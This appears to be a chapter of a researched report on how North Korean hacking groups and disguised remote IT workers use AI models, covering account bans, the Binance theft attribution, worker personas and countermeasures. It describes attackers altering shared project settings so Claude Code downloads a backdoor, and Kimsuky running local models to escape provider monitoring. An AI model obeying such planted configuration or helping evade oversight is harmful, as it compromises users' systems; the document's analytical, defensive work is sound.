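The next month OpenAI banned a small cluster of accounts whose behaviour matched that of Kimsuky and a second North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency. While asking for help with their code, the users revealed the web addresses of malicious programs that security companies did not yet know about. OpenAI shared the programs so that antivirus software could recognise them. Using a commercial model is therefore risky for hackers, because an American company can see the unfinished work they submit.

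The hackers in the North Korean malware case that Anthropic published in August 2025 never sent Claude a prompt, although the case is sometimes cited as proof that they used it to improve malicious software. On 22 October 2024, somebody behind the Contagious Interview campaign created four accounts. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without using them. Anthropic inferred what they may have wanted, such as better malware and convincing technical tests for job applicants, from the campaign's earlier behaviour. The campaign continued after the ban and developed new malicious programs. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, it has compromised more than 140 victims.

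In the Contagious Interview campaign, someone posing as a recruiter contacts a software developer, arranges an interview and sends a test or a program that infects the developer's computer. In November 2025 the security company Validin described a fake job portal that the campaign used to lure applicants by impersonating AI companies, including Anthropic, and cryptocurrency firms. Building such a portal does not require a language model, although one could write the job advertisements.

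In November, Google (2025) announced that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time and had begun to experiment with new kinds of operation, including malicious software that rewrites its own code. However, it attributed the new techniques to "bad actors" in general, and only familiar uses to North Korea. In February 2026, Google still had not seen any state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

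The strongest evidence that a North Korean group has gone further is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), which reports that APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google concluded that this gave the group a stock of attacks that would be impractical to manage without AI.

A skilled person could do each of those checks, so the gain is still time. At that scale, though, saving time starts to amount to gaining an ability. If checking one flaw takes an analyst two hours (an invented but plausible figure), then 3,000 flaws take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and by then the victims would have repaired most of them. A group that can finish in a week can use flaws it would otherwise have had to ignore. Google did not connect APT45's requests with any particular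 break-in, so how much the group gained in practice is unknown. The same report describes the first attack that Google believes somebody developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw, but the attackers were criminals whom Google did not link to North Korea.

In November 2026 Google reported a different kind of misuse, in which UNC1069 used victims' own AI programming tool to install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. The group attacked cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe, starting with fake recruiters whose profile pictures were recognisably AI-generated, according to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026). Once inside a firm's code store, the hackers altered shared project settings so that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, downloaded the backdoor when an employee opened the project. Google called this an evolution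 in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon, according to *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (Bureau of AI, 2026). This method was new, but it relied on programmers' trust in their AI tools rather than on a clever model, much as earlier hackers had exploited trust in ordinary software updates.

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure is more alarming about what models can do. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) reports that attackers used Claude in autonomous operations, from reconnaissance to data theft. This does not establish that any of the attackers were North Korean.

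### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the biggest theft of its kind and roughly four times the size of the Bybit theft. Two days later the FBI publicly attributed it to TraderTraitor. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, named the same group, and the head of its competitor Chainalysis thought TraderTraitor was probably responsible. Such companies can follow stolen coins because most blockchains are public ledgers, and they can compare the thieves' methods with those used in earlier thefts. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, denied any North Korean role and called the accusation "absurd" (Greig 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). The attribution is fairly strong because the FBI and specialist companies agree on it, but they often share data,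 so their conclusions are not fully independent.

The role of AI is much less certain. Binance mentions AI tools twice in its account of the attack, both times referring to tools that its own staff used or wanted to use. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and other developers. In September a fake recruiter interviewed another engineer by video and sent an infected assignment. On 20 October the intruders used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach a credential for deploying software, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Nine days later they reached the systems that approve withdrawals. A headline that says hackers used an AI tool in the theft is therefore accurate, but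 readers could easily take it to mean that the hackers brought their own model.

The claim that North Korean hackers used their own models comes from outside experts. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that some experts infer this from the complexity and precision of recent attacks. They think the hackers use models to study targets and deceive employees. The article also cites an April report by TRM Labs, which found that the newest thefts took weeks of targeted manipulation, whereas earlier ones often needed only a stolen key. TRM Labs mentioned AI as one possible explanation, along with face-to-face meetings with the victims. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed the use of AI, although its headline presents it as fact.

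The complexity of a theft is weak evidence that AI helped the hackers, because a well-funded team can prepare carefully without a language model. TraderTraitor had years of practice and had stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit before the Binance theft. Rising losses are also weak evidence, because one theft from a large exchange can account for most of a year's total.

Other analysts see the hackers' speed as evidence that they used AI. The hackers moved the money in as little as 20 minutes, and Chainalysis researchers told Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, that people could not have approved the transactions one by one. "It had to have been done by a computer," said Eric Jardine, the company's head of research. That is convincing evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can also send payments. The same is true of the laundering, in which Elliptic, another tracing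 company, counted about 12,000 wallets and a move to a new one every 25 seconds. A short program could easily keep up that rate for the roughly three and a half days required, though a person would find it exhausting to do so without a break.

Better evidence would be a record of the hackers' requests to a model, or files from their computers, but neither is public. TraderTraitor quite likely uses language models somewhere in its work, as other North Korean groups do, but there is no public evidence that the Binance theft depended on one.

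### How companies identify the accounts

Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group is behind an account or an attack. AI companies start with technical traces, such as the internet address from which a user connects. Anthropic recognised the four Contagious Interview accounts because the hackers used addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published. OpenAI found its February 2025 cluster after a tip from another company. This method works well against careless hackers but may miss a group that rents new servers and invents new identities.

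Users' requests are a second kind of evidence, especially when they match a later attack. Google once saw an unidentified group use Gemini to search for particular email addresses, and the same addresses received phishing emails soon afterwards. That match connects the model to a real operation. Google's published passage on UNC2970 describes the group's research but no attack that followed, so it is weaker evidence of harm.

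A group can be mislabelled even when the technical evidence is matched correctly. SC Media treats Famous Chollima and APT37 as the same group, while Anthropic's report identifies Famous Chollima with UNC5342. Most researchers regard APT37 as a separate group that specialises in espionage. The attribution to North Korea would still be correct, but the mistake could lead a reader to count one group's activity twice or to blame a theft on an espionage group.

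Each company also sees only its own service and cannot count the accounts it fails to detect. When Anthropic closes an account, it cannot tell whether the user has moved to Gemini. Google's May report describes software that gives hackers anonymous access to commercial models and registers accounts automatically, so an account's details may reveal little about the person using it. The companies also decide what to publish, and what they publish affects their business. Google sells both security services and Gemini, so it benefits from reports that hackers are dangerous and from reports that Gemini gave them little help.

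Privately run models are the largest gap in AI companies' records of North Korean hacking. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky had used AI tools on its own computers to avoid monitoring. Researchers discovered this by observing the group's infrastructure, and no AI company's account records would have revealed it. With an open-weight model, Kimsuky doesn't have to show its code or targets to anyone. If American companies report fewer North Korean accounts in future, the reason may be that the hackers have switched to models they run themselves.

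## How disguised IT workers use AI to get and keep remote jobs

North Korea also earns foreign currency through its IT worker scheme, in which North Koreans take remote technology jobs under false identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October, says that thousands of state-controlled workers do this and that the government keeps an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue. The money helps to fund nuclear weapons and other military programmes.

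### How the scheme works

Many of the workers live in North Korea, China or Russia, and others live in South-East Asia and Africa. An employer in the United States would be suspicious if a supposedly American employee logged in from China. The worker therefore steals, rents or invents an American identity and asks the employer to send the company laptop to a helper's address in the United States. The helper connects it to a home internet line, and the worker controls it from abroad. A home that hosts several of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

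The scheme predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. *Jasper Sleet*, a June 2025 Microsoft report named after the company's term for these workers, cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed them between 2020 and 2022.

Some workers also steal data, or threaten to publish it unless their employer pays them. A few have probably taken part in cryptocurrency thefts, according to an October 2025 report by the eleven-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). One case is the 2024 theft of $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) notes that the thieves then struggled to move the coins, which suggests they were programmers who saw an opportunity rather than a trained hacking unit. It criticises the MSMT for treating the workers as a branch of the hacking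 programme, when many may only be working for wages.

### What the workers used Claude for

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report has the most detailed public description of how these workers use a language model. Anthropic started from published research on the scheme, used privately shared information from other organisations to find more accounts, and divided the activity into four phases.

In the first phase, workers built a persona, using Claude to write a matching career history, project portfolio and cultural details. Anthropic illustrates this with simulated prompts, which may not be users' exact words. In one, a user building an Australian identity asks which country the University of Technology Sydney is in. In another, a user asks for a career summary in simple English, without words that sound like AI.

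In the second phase, applying and interviewing, the workers tailored résumés and cover letters to specific job ads and rehearsed answers. They also got help from Claude during live coding tests. This help probably matters most to employers, because these tests are supposed to show what an applicant can do alone.

In the third phase, the job itself, workers asked Claude to write and correct code, explain colleagues' messages and draft replies. About 80 per cent of the use Anthropic saw was consistent with holding a job.

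Anthropic names no use of Claude in the fourth phase, passing on the money. Workers often ask for payment in cryptocurrency or through a transfer service, or give the bank account of a third party who forwards the money for a fee, none of which requires a language model. In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian whom it accused of helping to turn cryptocurrency into dollars in transfers worth $600,000 (The Washington Times, 2025).

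Anthropic also sorted the activity by type of task:

| Type of task | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (the software on the server) | 3% |

Programming makes up 90 per cent of this table, more than the 80 per cent that fits active employment, possibly because some of the code was for portfolios or hiring tests. The table is a rough guide, since it has no row for inventing personas or answering colleagues, both of which Anthropic describes.

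### Whether AI replaces elite training

Anthropic's main finding is that these workers did not seem able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet held skilled jobs. The simulated prompts include questions about how to use Outlook, what a standard database address means and what a colleague's remark about a picnic meant.

Earlier IT workers spent years in specialised training at places such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology, so the state could send out only as many workers as it could train. Anthropic argues that Claude and similar models have removed this limit, because people with little training can now use them to write code and communicate in English.

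AI may also let each worker hold more jobs. If a job took 40 hours a week without AI and 15 with it (both figures are invented), a worker who could manage one job could now manage three in 45 hours. This would help a highly trained programmer as much as a beginner.

The evidence that the workers depend on AI is weaker than Anthropic's wording suggests, because it is a record of their requests, and good programmers also ask AI to do work they could do themselves. Anthropic's statement that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies is based on public reporting, not its own data.

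Other observers disagree about the workers' skills. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued jointly, says the workers often have high-level skills. Microsoft calls them highly skilled and reports that some victims counted them among their most talented employees. But the identity-management company Okta describes "minimally skilled" workers whom AI tools keep in software jobs long enough to make the effort worthwhile.

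The person an employer meets is often not the person who writes the code. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a recruit with no technical skills whom a cell chose for her spoken English. Within days of arriving, she had an interview with a client's chief executive, while others did the technical work. This evidence comes from one cell, but it is unusually direct, because McKenzie, an independent researcher, had persuaded the group to send invitations to its internal chat channels.

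Some teams also subcontract whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, according to the FBI. This gets around the shortage of trained workers, with or without AI. A Claude account in the name of an invented American engineer could therefore belong to a trained North Korean, an interviewer who cannot program or a freelancer who may not know who the real client is. Anthropic is probably right that many of the users it observed depended on Claude, but that doesn't show that the typical North Korean worker does.

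### Helpers, voices and altered video

OpenAI saw much the same pattern as Anthropic, but earlier. Its *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, published in February 2025, describes dozens of banned accounts whose users wrote résumés, answered interview questions and did daily work with ChatGPT. They also made up referees for the fictitious applicants and wrote excuses for working odd hours or avoiding video calls.

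In June OpenAI published a second case study, which suggested a division of labour. Core operators tried to generate résumés automatically from job descriptions and persona profiles, and drafted advertisements for contractors. Other users, probably those contractors and some apparently in Africa, used ChatGPT to fill in applications and to ask when they would be paid. OpenAI could not determine anyone's nationality or whether the applications succeeded. It linked the accounts to North Korea only because their behaviour matched published descriptions of the scheme.

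Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*, from April 2025, focuses on the workers' helpers, whom the company calls facilitators. They logged in to services that show many personas' messages on one screen, test résumés against the software employers use to screen applicants, and run practice interviews with AI feedback. They also used recruiting platforms, where Okta suspects they posted fake vacancies to study genuine applicants' résumés. Okta sees only the logins, so it infers each use from what the service offers. That inference is fairly safe for a résumé tester, which has one main function, but much less safe for a general chatbot.

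Microsoft has better evidence on photographs, from a public online repository it found in October 2024. The repository contained workers' real and AI-enhanced pictures, along with résumés, instructions and payment records. The workers had used a face-swapping program to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and to make portraits look more professional. Sometimes the same portrait, slightly altered, appeared on the résumés of two different people. Microsoft (2026) reported that by March 2026 the workers were also using voice-changing software in interviews to hide their accents.

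The evidence for altered video is weaker. Okta says that interviewers had recorded an unspecified number of applicants using "deepfake" video, in which software replaces a person's face as they speak. These applicants were strongly suspected of being fake personas created by North Korea. Two months later, Microsoft had still not directly observed the workers combining AI voice and video. Its 2026 report lists video overlays among the methods of attackers in general, but its examples for Jasper Sleet are photographs and voices. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, June 2026) reported that the security company Nisos had got inside a cell that used AI in interviews.

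Microsoft suggested in 2025 that combining convincing AI-generated voice and video might let the workers stop paying people to stand in for them. So far the opposite seems to have happened, partly because a real American face is still more reliable than a generated one. The FBI said in an October 2026 notice that the workers pay Americans for a growing range of services, including appearing on camera, attending interviews and giving fingerprints.

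### How large the scheme is

In August 2025 CyberScoop reported that the security company CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 incidents in twelve months in which North Koreans had obtained remote jobs. CrowdStrike calls the group responsible Famous Chollima and said the group's activity had risen by 220 per cent. If incidents rose at the same rate, there were about 100 the year before.

US court cases give smaller but firmer numbers. A January 2025 indictment accused two North Koreans and three helpers of obtaining work at 64 or more American companies between 2018 and 2024. Ten of those companies paid at least $866,255, or about $87,000 each. At that average, 64 companies would have paid about $5.5 million, but the ten may not be typical. In a case announced in October 2026, prosecutors alleged that a group had earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies since 2019 (Greig,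 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

The US Treasury estimates that the whole scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, and that the best earn considerably more. At those rates, $800 million would be the annual pay of roughly 6,700 to 19,000 workers. The lower end fits the FBI's estimate of "thousands" of workers, so the Treasury and MSMT figures are compatible, but they are not independent, since the United States belongs to the MSMT. North Korea's UN mission called the MSMT illegal and its findings fabricated, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion as North Korea Denounces Monitoring*.

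Counts of detected cases can't establish how many disguised workers there are. A company that never discovers its false employee reports nothing, while one worker with four jobs may be counted as four incidents. Detections also rise when employers learn what to look for, even if the number of workers stays the same. CrowdStrike's figures come from its own investigations, so they depend on who its customers are.

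The figures depend on how companies define the activity, too. Famous Chollima also spreads malware through fake job offers, so not all growth in its activity comes from disguised employment. NDTV reports that CrowdStrike attributed 47 per cent of state-backed activity against technology firms to Famous Chollima. SME Channels' *CrowdStrike Report Warns AI Race Is Fueling a New Wave of Cyber* reports that CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" in the same sector to groups linked to China. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must be measured against different totals. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) began to include automated attacks, which makes its totals hard to compare with those of earlier years.

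None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Incidents rose while language models improved, but the workers also hired more helpers and employers became more alert. No company or government has published the comparison needed to test AI's effect fairly, which is how often applications succeed, and how long the jobs last, with and without a model. AI very probably saves the workers time, since they use it every day, but how much of the $800 million it accounts for is unknown.

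### Bans, identity checks and prosecutions

AI companies respond mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and improved its tools for matching new accounts to known signs of the scheme. Microsoft had suspended 3,000 of the workers' email accounts by June 2025. Like the hackers, banned workers can switch to another model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The information gained from the bans, which OpenAI shares with other companies and the authorities, probably does more good than the bans themselves.

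Employers can check identities more carefully. The security company Huntress examined five suspected workers in 2026, some of them in healthcare and sales, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). Two had submitted photographs of the same Chinese identity card, recognizable by the damage on its back. Three accounts were busiest at midnight Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang but also in Seoul and Tokyo, so the hour supports the suspicion only in combination with the other evidence.

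The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict controls can harm legitimate employees. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 20 are disguised North Koreans. A check that catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 North Koreans and about 200 innocent people. If everyone flagged then took a second, unrelated check with the same error rates, about 16 North Koreans and only 4 innocent people would fail both. This supports what the FBI calls "identity in depth", several layers of checks that continue after hiring. But the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and a paid American who appears on camera, shows a real passport and gives fingerprints can defeat several at once.

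Prosecutors concentrate on the helpers, who are within their reach. American authorities raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 2025. In September 2026 they searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home. This fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their machines over more and smaller farms so that they lose less in any one raid. The workers also look for helpers among people in financial difficulty, who are easy to replace.

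The United States and ten Asian and European allies issued the alert of 31 July 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. and allies say North Korea IT workers are funding country nuclear programs* (2026). The governments urge companies to verify documents strictly and interview applicants in person, and they list warning signs such as manipulated video, unusually low rates and requests for cryptocurrency. Another sign is a profile that reads like a poor machine translation, but the governments concede that language models can now produce convincing profiles. They also remind employers that paying a North Korean worker may be illegal even if the employer was deceived about the worker's identity.

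The alert creates no new obligations. Resolution 2397 already requires UN member states to send home North Koreans who earn income in their territory, with few exceptions. China and Russia, where many of the workers live, are bound by that resolution but did not join in issuing the alert.
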